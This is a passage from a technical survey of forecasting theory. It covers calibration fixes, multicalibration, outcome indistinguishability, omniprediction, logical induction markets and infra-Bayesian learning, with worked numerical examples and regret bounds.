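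Foster and Hart reply that calibration is still worth having if it comes on top of accuracy. They give a simple rule, which they call calibeating, for adding it to any existing forecaster. The rule replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave that same probability. On any sequence, this eventually lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration score. In the alternating example, the 75% and 25% forecasts become 100% and 0% after one use of each. If the coin learner rounded its forecasts to whole percentages, the rule would replace its 75% with a number near 50% on a fair coin, lowering its Brier score from about 0.31 to about 0.25. Dawid called this kind of correction incoherent for a Bayesian. The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated themselves, but a randomized version of the rule ensures that they are.

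Calibeating improves the forecasts but not the sorting. If the original forecaster always gives 50% in alternating weather, the corrected forecasts stay close to 50%. U-calibration has the same limitation. It guarantees low regret simultaneously for every bounded loss that rewards honest probabilities, but regret is measured against the best constant forecast, which in alternating weather is 50%. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing algorithms achieve regret of order √T for all these losses, and shows how one forecaster can do better on easier losses such as squared error.

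To do better, the forecaster needs information that distinguishes one day from another. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting can combine calibration with low regret against all linear functions of any chosen inputs, up to a limit on the functions' size. If yesterday's weather is one of the inputs, the function "1 minus yesterday's weather" perfectly forecasts the alternating sequence, so the algorithm's average squared error goes to zero. The accuracy guarantee is therefore again relative to a comparison class, which may not contain a good predictor.

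Richer calibration tests have a similar effect. Dawid's example is a Bayesian who believes that each day's rain is an independent flip of a coin with unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior over the bias. After r rainy days out of n, this forecaster gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), and is calibrated on any sequence in which the overall frequency of rain converges. If rainy and dry days alternate, the forecasts converge to 1/2 and pass the ordinary test, but on days after rain, which are always dry, they are too high by about 1/2. Requiring calibration on such subsets of days as well makes the task harder. Collina, Lu and colleagues prove in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* that three groups of rounds are enough to force a total error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds if membership in a group can depend on the forecast. The best forecasters have a smaller total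 error under ordinary calibration.

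## Forecasts that no limited test can fault

Extra tests, such as checking calibration on the days after rain, reveal more failures. But no limited learner can pass every possible test, since one of them compares each forecast with the exact truth. Some computer scientists therefore fix a set of tests in advance, usually ones that an observer with limited computing power could run, and require the forecasts to pass only those.

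### Calibration within subgroups

Suppose a hospital forecasts a 60% chance of surviving five years for each of 1,000 patients, and 600 of them survive. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But only 60 of the 200 patients with diabetes survive, compared with 540 of the other 800. The forecast should have been 30% for patients with diabetes and 67.5% for the rest.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect against this kind of failure. It requires forecasts to be calibrated within every set in a chosen collection of possibly overlapping sets. If one set is patients with diabetes, then about 60% of those given a 60% chance of survival must survive. Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that only requires the average forecast in each set to match the frequency of the event there. If half of a group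 survives, giving a random half of its members a 20% chance and the rest 80% is right on average, but neither forecast is calibrated because about half of the people given each one survive.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, treat the forecasts as a way of generating imitation data. For each patient, one flips a coin that lands heads with the forecast probability and records the result as that patient's outcome. A test is a program that examines a patient's record and outcome and accepts or rejects them. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if every test A in the set satisfies

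|P(A accepts a real outcome) − P(A accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

The hospital's forecasts fail a test that accepts patients who have diabetes and survive. The test accepts 6% of the real cases and 12% of the simulated ones, so the gap is 0.06.

### Repairing a forecast that fails

The repair resembles boosting, a standard method that builds an accurate predictor by adding many simple corrections. An auditor looks for a test with a gap above ε, the algorithm shifts the forecasts that failed the test, and the auditor looks again.

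With ε = 0.05, the forecasts fail the diabetes test, so the algorithm lowers the forecast for patients with diabetes from 60% to 30%. The patients who still have a forecast of 60% survive 67.5% of the time. A test that accepts survivors with a forecast of 60% has a gap of 0.06, which exceeds ε, so the algorithm raises these patients' forecast to 67.5%. The forecasts for both groups are then calibrated.

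This process ends because each correction reduces the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount. If a test singles out a fraction μ of the patients, and their forecasts are wrong by δ on average, its gap is μδ. Shifting those forecasts by δ reduces the average squared distance by μδ², which is at least the square of the gap and therefore more than ε². If every forecast starts at 1/2, the initial distance is at most 1/4, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 for ε = 0.05.

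Only this proof uses the true probabilities. The algorithm needs just enough records to estimate each test's gap, and this number grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. The finished predictor is a list of corrections, each about as complex as one test. If the tests are programs of size s, the predictor's size is therefore of order s/ε², even if the process that determines survival is too complicated for any computer to simulate. Finding a failing test can still be slow, because the simplest auditor tries them all.

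Forecasts that pass every limited test may still be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the people are certain to experience an event and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient program can tell the two groups apart. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test, although it is wrong by 1/2 for every person.

### What a test may look at

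Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and illustrate them with a medical board auditing a hospital's program. In the table, s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries a test may make, d is the number of bits that describe a person, and c is a constant.

| Access | What the test can use | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The person's record and outcome | about s/ε² |
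| Sample | Also the forecast for that person | about s/ε² |
| Oracle | Also the forecasts for other people it chooses | up to s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code | Also the predictor's program | up to d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

The first level is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy and the second to multicalibration. None of the sizes depends on how complex the truth is, but the last two grow extremely fast as ε shrinks.

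Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Suppose the outcomes encode the answers to a series of computations, each harder than the one before. A fast test could not carry out the hardest computation, but it can query the predictor for the answers to slightly easier ones and use them to check the answer to the next. To pass all such tests, the predictor has to get even the hardest answers right. Dwork and colleagues use this argument to show that, under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, no general construction keeps the predictor's size polynomial in both s and 1/ε. They conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as the scores courts use, should at least be able to query the program that produces them, because past predictions alone support much weaker tests.

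### One forecast for many losses

Forecasts that pass the right tests can serve people with different aims. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care doctor and an actuary. The doctor may mainly want to minimize the number of wrong calls, while the actuary needs precise probabilities and may prefer squared error. The usual approach is to train a separate model for each. Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2022 that a single forecast, which they called an omnipredictor, can serve a whole class of loss functions.

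Each user treats the forecast as the true probability and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If the forecast is 30%, the doctor predicts that the event will not happen and the actuary reports 0.3. An omnipredictor guarantees that, for every loss function in the class, the user's average loss is at most slightly higher than the average loss of the best hypothesis in a comparison class. U-calibration offered a similar guarantee, but only against constant forecasts.

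In 2023 Gopalan and colleagues derived omniprediction from two conditions. Hypothesis OI requires each hypothesis to have about the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes, and Decision OI requires the same of the users' actions. If both hold to within ε, then for any hypothesis h

user's real loss ≤ user's simulated loss + ε

≤ h's simulated loss + ε

≤ h's real loss + 2ε

The middle step holds because the forecasts are the true probabilities of the simulated outcomes, so no hypothesis can do better on those outcomes than a user who trusts the forecasts.

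The 2023 method needed data in proportion to 1/ε¹⁰, while 1/ε² is enough for a single loss. Halving the error therefore took about a thousand times as much data instead of four times as much. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, removed the need for nearly all of this extra data. They showed that Decision OI only requires errors to cancel among all the forecasts below any given threshold, so full calibration is unnecessary. On arbitrary sequences, their algorithm has regret of order √(T log N) against N hypotheses, up to logarithmic factors, for all losses that change gradually with the forecast. This rate is nearly the best possible even for one such loss. For independent draws, their results also cover losses that jump as the forecast changes.

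Balakrishnan and colleagues extended the guarantee to every subgroup in a chosen collection. This takes on the order of 1/ε² samples if the forecaster may randomize and 1/ε³ if not. The permitted error is larger for smaller groups. For a group with 1% of the population, it is ten times ε.

The problem gets much harder when there are more than two possible outcomes. The method Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) give in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* needs on the order of (1/ε)^(k+1) cases for k outcomes. With ten possible diagnoses and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 billion cases, ignoring constants. They point out that any method based on calibration and multiaccuracy needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with k.

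### Richer outcomes on arbitrary sequences

Dwork and colleagues assumed independent draws and concentrated on yes-or-no outcomes. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops both restrictions by extending defensive forecasting. In each round, its algorithm issues a distribution over outcomes, which may be categories, numbers or lists of numbers. After T rounds, the total gap between real and simulated outcomes is of order √T for every test in certain infinite families. Chance alone would produce a gap of that order even if the outcomes were drawn from the forecasts. The T^(2/3) lower bound for calibration within groups does not apply, because it concerns a stricter measure of error.

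One example is predicting the next word in a text. The tests are linear functions of a numerical summary of the text so far, such as one produced by a language model. If the summary and the test each have length at most 1, the average gap after 10,000 words is at most 0.04, however the text is produced.

Another example is forecasting each day's rain in all 50 US states. The tests can check whether the average for each state is right given the weather conditions, and whether the forecasts capture how rain in one state correlates with rain in another. The algorithm passes these tests with a distribution that allows only 51 patterns of rainfall across the country each day. A real day would match one of these patterns exactly only by coincidence, but the tests cannot detect this because they examine only averages and products of two states' rainfall. Someone planning for floods in three states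 at once would need a test that covers three states together.

### Two predictors that defeat every forecaster

In October 2026, Liu, Luo and Ratliff proved in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* that on arbitrary sequences no forecaster can have low regret for every bounded proper loss at once. A proper loss has its lowest expected value when the forecast equals the event's true probability, but it may still jump at a threshold v. For example, the loss may be v when the forecast is above v and the event does not happen, 1 − v when the forecast is below v and the event happens, and 0 otherwise.

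The forecaster competes with only two predictors, one that forecasts x when given an input x and one that forecasts x + 1/4. The adversary uses the halving trick that made thresholds impossible to learn. It starts with the interval from 1/3 to 5/12. In each round it presents the midpoint of the current interval as x and flips a fair coin for the outcome, then keeps the lower half after a 1 or the upper half after a 0. At the end, some threshold v lies below every x whose outcome was 1 and above every x whose outcome was 0. Predicting 1 whenever the first predictor's forecast exceeded v would therefore have been correct in every round, and so would using the second predictor with a threshold of v + 1/4.

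The forecaster can't predict the flips and doesn't know the threshold in the user's loss. A forecast of 1/2 or more is above v, so the loss is at least 1/3 if the threshold is v and the outcome is 0. A forecast below 1/2 is below v + 1/4, so the loss is at least 1/3 if the threshold is v + 1/4 and the outcome is 1. If the adversary also chooses the threshold by a fair coin flip, the expected loss per round is at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. One predictor has zero loss, so the regret is at least T/12 for at least one of the two thresholds.

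The adversary needs increasingly precise inputs, as in the original threshold example. Okoroafor and colleagues' guarantee for losses that jump therefore still holds on arbitrary sequences if the predictors' forecasts all come from a fixed finite list, such as whole percentages. It also holds for independent draws, because no adversary chooses the inputs. Liu and colleagues show that excluding losses that jump also helps. For all mixable proper losses at once, the best possible regret is of order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. The same forecaster can keep its regret constant for log loss and squared error.

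### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar standard to beliefs about mathematics, where a bounded reasoner lacks time rather than data. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

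In this model, the reasoner posts a daily price for every mathematical statement, which serves as the statement's probability. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process of deduction proves theorems one after another. The tests are traders, programs that devise a strategy for buying and selling shares at each day's prices. A trader's running time on day n may be at most polynomial in n.

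A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without bound. The value of its shares is uncertain, so the definition considers every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. Its losses could never exceed what it spent before the proof appeared, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market.

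Setting the prices is difficult because the traders respond to them. For example, a statement might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do neither at some price in between. Defensive forecasting finds a safe forecast in the same way.

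Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. Every day it searches for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The list eventually includes every efficient trader, so none can gain without bound. Kosoy has used a similar market for forecasting with incomplete hypotheses.

### What the market learns

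The prices converge, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Their limits are also logically consistent. By contrast, the beliefs of a Bayesian with a computable prior over mathematical statements never converge.

The market also learns many patterns long before anyone could prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program on input n proves that its output for n is 0, 1 or 2, but the run might finish long after day n, even though the statement itself can be written down quickly. A trader can buy a share whenever the price of the nth statement on day n is below 99 cents, wait for the proof, and then start again. If the trader could do this infinitely often, it would gain at least a cent each time and exploit the market. From some day on, the price of the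 nth statement on day n must therefore be at least 99 cents, however long the proofs take. Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning in a timely manner. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of pi, the market similarly learns to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents.

Calibration is harder to guarantee because the answers can arrive very late. Suppose the statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. All the statements in a cluster are true if a certain digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. If nobody can compute the digit in time, 50% is the right probability for each statement. But after a cluster of true statements, at least 90% of the statements given that probability so far are true.

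*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that regret can mislead in the same way, using coin flips instead of digits. After a large cluster of heads, a gambler who always forecast heads with certainty has an average squared error of at most about 0.1, while the correct forecast of 50% has 0.25. A gambler who always forecast tails has the same advantage after a large cluster of tails. No forecaster can keep its average regret near zero against both gamblers.

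The logical induction criterion therefore guarantees calibration only under certain conditions. Among statements priced near 80 cents, if the fraction that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Otherwise, it keeps returning to about 80%. The guarantee is stronger on subsequences sparse enough that the answers to earlier statements can be computed before the next price is due. On these, the market's average error converges to zero, even if one selects the statements by an efficient rule that depends continuously on the prices.

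All these guarantees are asymptotic. The criterion puts no useful limit on when the market will learn a given pattern, so its prices may be poor for any period that matters in practice. The algorithm also needs an enormous amount of computation, because it has to simulate ever more traders and find prices that satisfy all of them together. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

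Some of the heavy computation is unavoidable. If an efficient trader could calculate each day's prices in advance, it could determine whether to buy or sell that day's version of the self-referential statement, and would win every time. The reasoner must therefore use more computing power than the traders that test it.

Logical induction also does not address how to act. It includes no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about, and a trader's profits measure only whether the prices were right, not whether anyone who relied on them chose well.

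## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A trader in a logical induction market can profit from one pattern in mathematics without modeling the rest of mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, applies a similar idea to learning about the world and adds a theory of how to act. Its hypotheses can leave most of the world unspecified, so a hypothesis can be small enough for a limited learner to use and still be exactly true of a much larger world.

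### A rule for every other bit

Appel and Kosoy first set out the theory under their online names, Diffractor and Vanessa. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) describes a learner that cannot learn its whole environment but might learn that "every other bit is a 0". Suppose that the even-numbered bits of a sequence are always 0, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and perhaps too complicated for any program to generate. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and bad guesses there can count against a hypothesis that is right about the even ones.

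For example, let hypothesis A be that even bits are always 0 and odd bits are fair coin flips. Let hypothesis B be that each even bit is 0 with probability 60% and each odd bit is 1 with probability 90%. If the even bits are all 0 and the odd bits all happen to be 1, A gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The odds in favour of B grow by 8% with every pair, or about 2,200-fold over 100 pairs. The learner eventually gives the next even bit only a 60% chance of being 0, although every even bit so far has been 0 and A contained the right rule for them.

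An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can consist of only the rule that every even-numbered bit is 0. In the simplest case, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. The credal set for this rule contains every distribution over infinite bit sequences in which all even-numbered bits are 0 with probability 1. The learner has Knightian uncertainty about which distribution in the set is right, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to them. Since the hypothesis does not constrain the odd-numbered bits, their values cannot be evidence against it.

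A Bayesian with a rich enough hypothesis class can learn at least simple rules without credal sets. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) cites a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which implies that the Solomonoff mixture learns to predict the even-numbered bits of a sequence if they never vary, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. According to the essay, it is unknown whether the mixture also learns the right probability when the even-numbered bits are random. The case for credal sets is therefore strongest for learners with much smaller classes.

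### Forecasts that converge to an incomplete model

Kosoy (2017) proved the main forecasting result in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, three years before infra-Bayesianism was named. The learner starts with a countable list of convex sets of distributions, which Kosoy calls incomplete models. With probability 1, the learner's forecasts converge to every set that contains the true process, so the learner can combine a rule about the even bits with another about every ninth bit. Within these sets, the process may be adversarial and even depend on the forecasts.

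The proof uses a market like that of logical induction. Suppose a share that pays a dollar if the next even-numbered bit is 0 costs 60 cents. The share is certain to pay under every distribution in the credal set, so a gambler can buy it and gain 40 cents each time if the rule is true. In general, when a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some bet has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. The forecaster's prices keep every gambler from winning without limit, so the prices cannot stay far from a set that contains the truth.

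This convergence is weaker than the Bayesian merging of opinions. Once a Bayesian whose prior includes the truth has learned it, even its forecasts of the very distant future are reliable, whereas Kosoy's forecasts become reliable over a period that, roughly speaking, the user has to choose beforehand. The proof shows that suitable prices exist, but not how much computation it would take to find them.

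### Choosing by the worst case

To act on a credal set Ψ, an infra-Bayesian agent values each option by its lowest expected reward:

E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ

The agent then picks the option with the highest minimum. Appel and Kosoy use the name Murphy for whatever selects the worst distribution. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change every round. The first guarantees an average of 0.3 and the second 0.4, so the agent plays the second.

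*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which such caution helps. Omega, an excellent predictor of both facts and people, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega picks one and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who treats the truth as independent of the bet expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But the Bayesian would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega can pick a question that the Bayesian will get wrong, so the Bayesian loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian whose credal set allows Omega to choose the question in any way declines, because the worst-case expected value of betting is negative.

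A Bayesian can also decline the bet by dropping the assumption that it is independent of the truth. The resulting causal beliefs are odd, according to the essay, but Omega's choice does correlate the bet with the truth. The example is therefore a problem for Bayesians who have not thought of Omega, and incomplete hypotheses address that situation.

### An update that keeps to the plan

Worst-case choice causes trouble when observations arrive. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with two environments in which the learner sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The learner has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. The rewards are:

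| Environment | Heads, says "heads" | Heads, says "tails" | Tails, says "heads" | Tails, says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the flip, the plan of always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees at least 0.5 in expectation. Saying whatever the coin shows would earn 1 in COPY but 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The other two plans guarantee at most 0.25. A learner that does not randomize should therefore plan to say "tails" every time.

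Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the learner updates each environment by Bayes' rule and looks only at what can still happen, both answers have a worst case of 0, so the learner no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

The remedy is to keep a record of the rewards that the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesianism replaces each probability distribution μ with an affine measure, or a-measure, which has a scale λ and a constant b. It values a reward function f at

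λ × E_μ[f] + b

When the learner observes an event L, it keeps only the part of each measure on which L happens. It then adds to b the expected reward from the part it has ruled out:

new b = old b + λ × E_μ[reward if L does not happen, and 0 otherwise]

At the start, both environments have λ = 1 and b = 0. After the coin lands heads, each keeps half of its probability. The plan to say "tails" on tails would have earned ½ × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and these become the two constants. The answers now have these values:

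- "heads": ½ × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY, and ½ × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS
- "tails": ½ × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY, and ½ × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS

The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, the same as before the flip, so the learner says "tails" as planned. A final rescaling subtracts 0.25 from every value and doubles the result, so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

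A set of a-measures normalized in this way is, roughly, an infradistribution, the theory's counterpart of a probability distribution. A credal set is the special case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0. If a set contains only one a-measure, its b adds the same amount to every option and cannot affect the choice, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

Unlike Bayes' rule, the update requires the learner to know its reward function and what it would have done if the coin had landed tails. If it had planned to say "heads" in that case, the constants would be 0 and 0.25, and "heads" would now be the better answer.

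Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, a standard framework since 1991, also uses sets of distributions and lowest expected values. Its usual update rule conditions each distribution in the set separately, which is what made the learner abandon its plan. The constants are therefore the main formal difference between Walley's credal sets and infradistributions. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an update equivalent to the one for infradistributions in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions. Kosoy and Appel's contribution was to combine these ideas with reinforcement learning theory.

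### Regret against a guarantee

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that chooses an action in each of T rounds, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns a credal set of outcomes to each action. A household robot, for example, might have fixed probabilities for how objects move but only sets of probabilities for what people do. The model is true if, in every round, the actual distribution of outcomes lies in the set that M gives for the chosen action. Nature may pick a different member each time and may take the whole history into account. The regret against M is the largest value, over all environments for which M is true, of

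T × (the highest average reward that M guarantees) − (the agent's expected total reward)

In the example with two slot machines, an agent that always plays the second has no regret, because the model guarantees only 0.4 per round. This holds even if the first machine pays 0.7 in every round and the second only 0.4. If the class also contains the true model "the first machine pays at least 0.6", an agent with low regret against both models has to earn about 0.6 per round. So an agent with low regret against every model earns at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees.

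Appel and Kosoy do not use regret against the best choice in hindsight because, in some of the problems they consider, this regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

### Which problems are learnable

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm's regret against every model in the class grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1, where T is the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Their test for learnability uses a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary models. A good agent should either earn close to what the true model guarantees or learn something that distinguishes the models. For small ε, the coefficient measures roughly how much reward the agent could still be missing if the true model's predictions lie within ε of the agent's forecasts.

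The problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can keep its forecasting errors small enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, the problem is not learnable. These results determine which classes are learnable but not how quickly. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2), leaving aside the contribution of forecasting errors. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are about 32,000 and 1,000. When the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the upper bound is of order √T and the lower bound does not apply.

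The forecasts again come from a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy take partly from logical induction. Each model has a bettor, and the bettors' total wealth is fixed, so the odds cannot stray outside a true model's credal set for long. With 1,000 models, the total error against any true model stays below 12.2 with probability 99%, however many rounds there are. (The error in each round is a squared distance between 0 and 1.)

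This is not quite enough for good decisions. Suppose a true model only sets a lower bound of 0.7 on a machine's payout. If the machine pays 0.8 and the market forecasts 0.9, the forecast is consistent with the model but too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the forecasts overestimate rewards.

They apply the method to robust Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and a robust one gives a set of such probabilities. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, their regret is of order

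H × √(S³AT)

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Most research on learning in robust decision processes starts from an accurate simulator and protects against real environments within a fixed distance of it. Appel and Kosoy's agent has no simulator. It learns from the actual environment which credal sets apply, and the sets can have any convex shape.

Some classes remain unlearnable even with credal sets, because one wrong move can do permanent damage and the agent cannot know in advance which move it is.

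### Experiments with a trapped arm

In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* described the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. The program stores an infradistribution as a list of the corners of its set of a-measures, much as a polygon can be described by its corners. Updating creates no new corners, so the list does not grow. When the set had a single member, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

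In the main experiment, the agent chose between two arms. One gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm gave rewards more often, but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky. The researchers compared it with greedy Bayesian agents, which always take the action with the highest expected reward.

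| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Regret here is relative to an agent that knows the true world. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and no better than the one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

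The trap also worked only because the Bayesian's prior was very wrong. The regrets in the table imply a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, for an expected loss of 10, while the better arm's advantage is 0.4. A Bayesian that knew which arm was better would avoid that arm if it gave a risky world a probability above 4%. The experiment shows protection against a confident mistake about a rare disaster, but a less confident prior would also have provided that protection.

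The agent also solved a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. It followed the best policy, taking the closed box alone when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. All these problems were tiny and stateless: an action never affected the situation the agent would face next. The researchers have yet to extend the method to large hypothesis classes or plans with several steps.

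### Objections to relying on the worst case

A common objection to infra-Bayesianism is that sensible people do not plan for the worst. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses a career on that basis. Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent can have an ordinary prior over many hypotheses, each of which is a credal set, and assumes the worst only within each set. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds.

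This reply makes the choice of credal sets crucial. In the slot machine example, an agent whose only hypothesis is the pair of intervals will never switch to the first machine, however often it pays. The researchers defend this behavior by arguing that an adversary might be making the first machine look attractive. But if no adversary exists, the agent loses money forever, and it can learn that there is no adversary only if its class contains a more specific hypothesis.

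Low regret does not guarantee that the agent uses what it has learned. Suppose an agent guesses the bits of the sequence whose even bits are always 0. Murphy knows the agent's policy but not its random choices, so the agent can use this rule to guarantee 75% correct guesses, with all of the even bits and half of the odd ones right. If the odd bits turn out to be easy and the agent gets them all right, it could miss half of the even bits and still have no regret relative to that guarantee. Kosoy's forecasting theorem rules this out for forecasts, but the regret bound does not rule it out for actions.

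*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that knows a hot stove burns and expects everything it cannot explain to go as badly as possible. If the agent then finds a coin in its pocket and the sun comes out, it is doing better than any of its hypotheses guarantees, so its regret bound does not rule out touching the stove. Kosoy replies that overall success matters more than any particular action.

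The problem shrinks as the hypotheses explain more of the agent's good luck. In another of the essay's examples, the bits are 0 at every position divisible by a square number larger than 1, such as 4 or 9, and 1 elsewhere. About 39% of the bits are 0, and the simple hypothesis "every bit at a position divisible by 4 or 9 is 0" predicts 33% of all bits. If a 1 and a foolish action each add one unit of loss, an agent with low regret against this hypothesis can act foolishly in at most about 6% of rounds.

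The essay finds no good way to cover the rest of the world with a hypothesis that limits the average harm from everything unexplained. A limit over any fixed number of rounds fails if good and bad periods keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life would have to depend on its length, which conflicts with the definition of learnability.

Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent indifferent to causing harm. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an extension in which the agent values the computations that the universe runs. Under its monotonicity principle, no event can have a negative value. Suppose that a second copy of a terrible experience adds almost nothing to the badness of the first, and that the agent's credal set allows the unobserved parts of the universe to contain anything. In the worst case, every possible torment is already happening somewhere. The agent would then create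 a suffering person in exchange for giving a child an ice cream, because the suffering would add almost no further badness and the ice cream would add something good. Kosoy replies that the principle requires Knightian uncertainty broad enough to allow anything to exist somewhere. Physicalism assumes this for mathematical convenience, and Kosoy says it is not known whether the assumption is necessary. Infra-Bayesianism in general does not require it, but the example shows that an agent with an overly broad credal set could be willing to cause serious harm.

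Computation is a more immediate obstacle. A limited learner may be able to store a credal set that has a short description, but finding the set's worst member means solving a game against Murphy. Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency, and they leave open whether any fast algorithm can match their √T rate for robust decision processes.

### Whether a partial hypothesis must still be true

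A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned whether a learner must be able to evaluate each hypothesis it holds, as the size argument for incomplete hypotheses assumes. Suppose a function maps every network to either the size of its largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general. But a learner that can choose its questions can tell which one the function gives by asking about a network of n points that are all connected to each other, since the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replied in the same discussion, accepting the example but calling such cases contrived. They argued that it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

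Incomplete hypotheses weaken the realizability assumption without removing it. Kosoy describes the 2017 setting as "partially realizable", since the convergence theorem applies only if some set in the list contains the true process. One can always satisfy this condition by including the set of all distributions, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing, so the theory helps only when an informative partial hypothesis is true.

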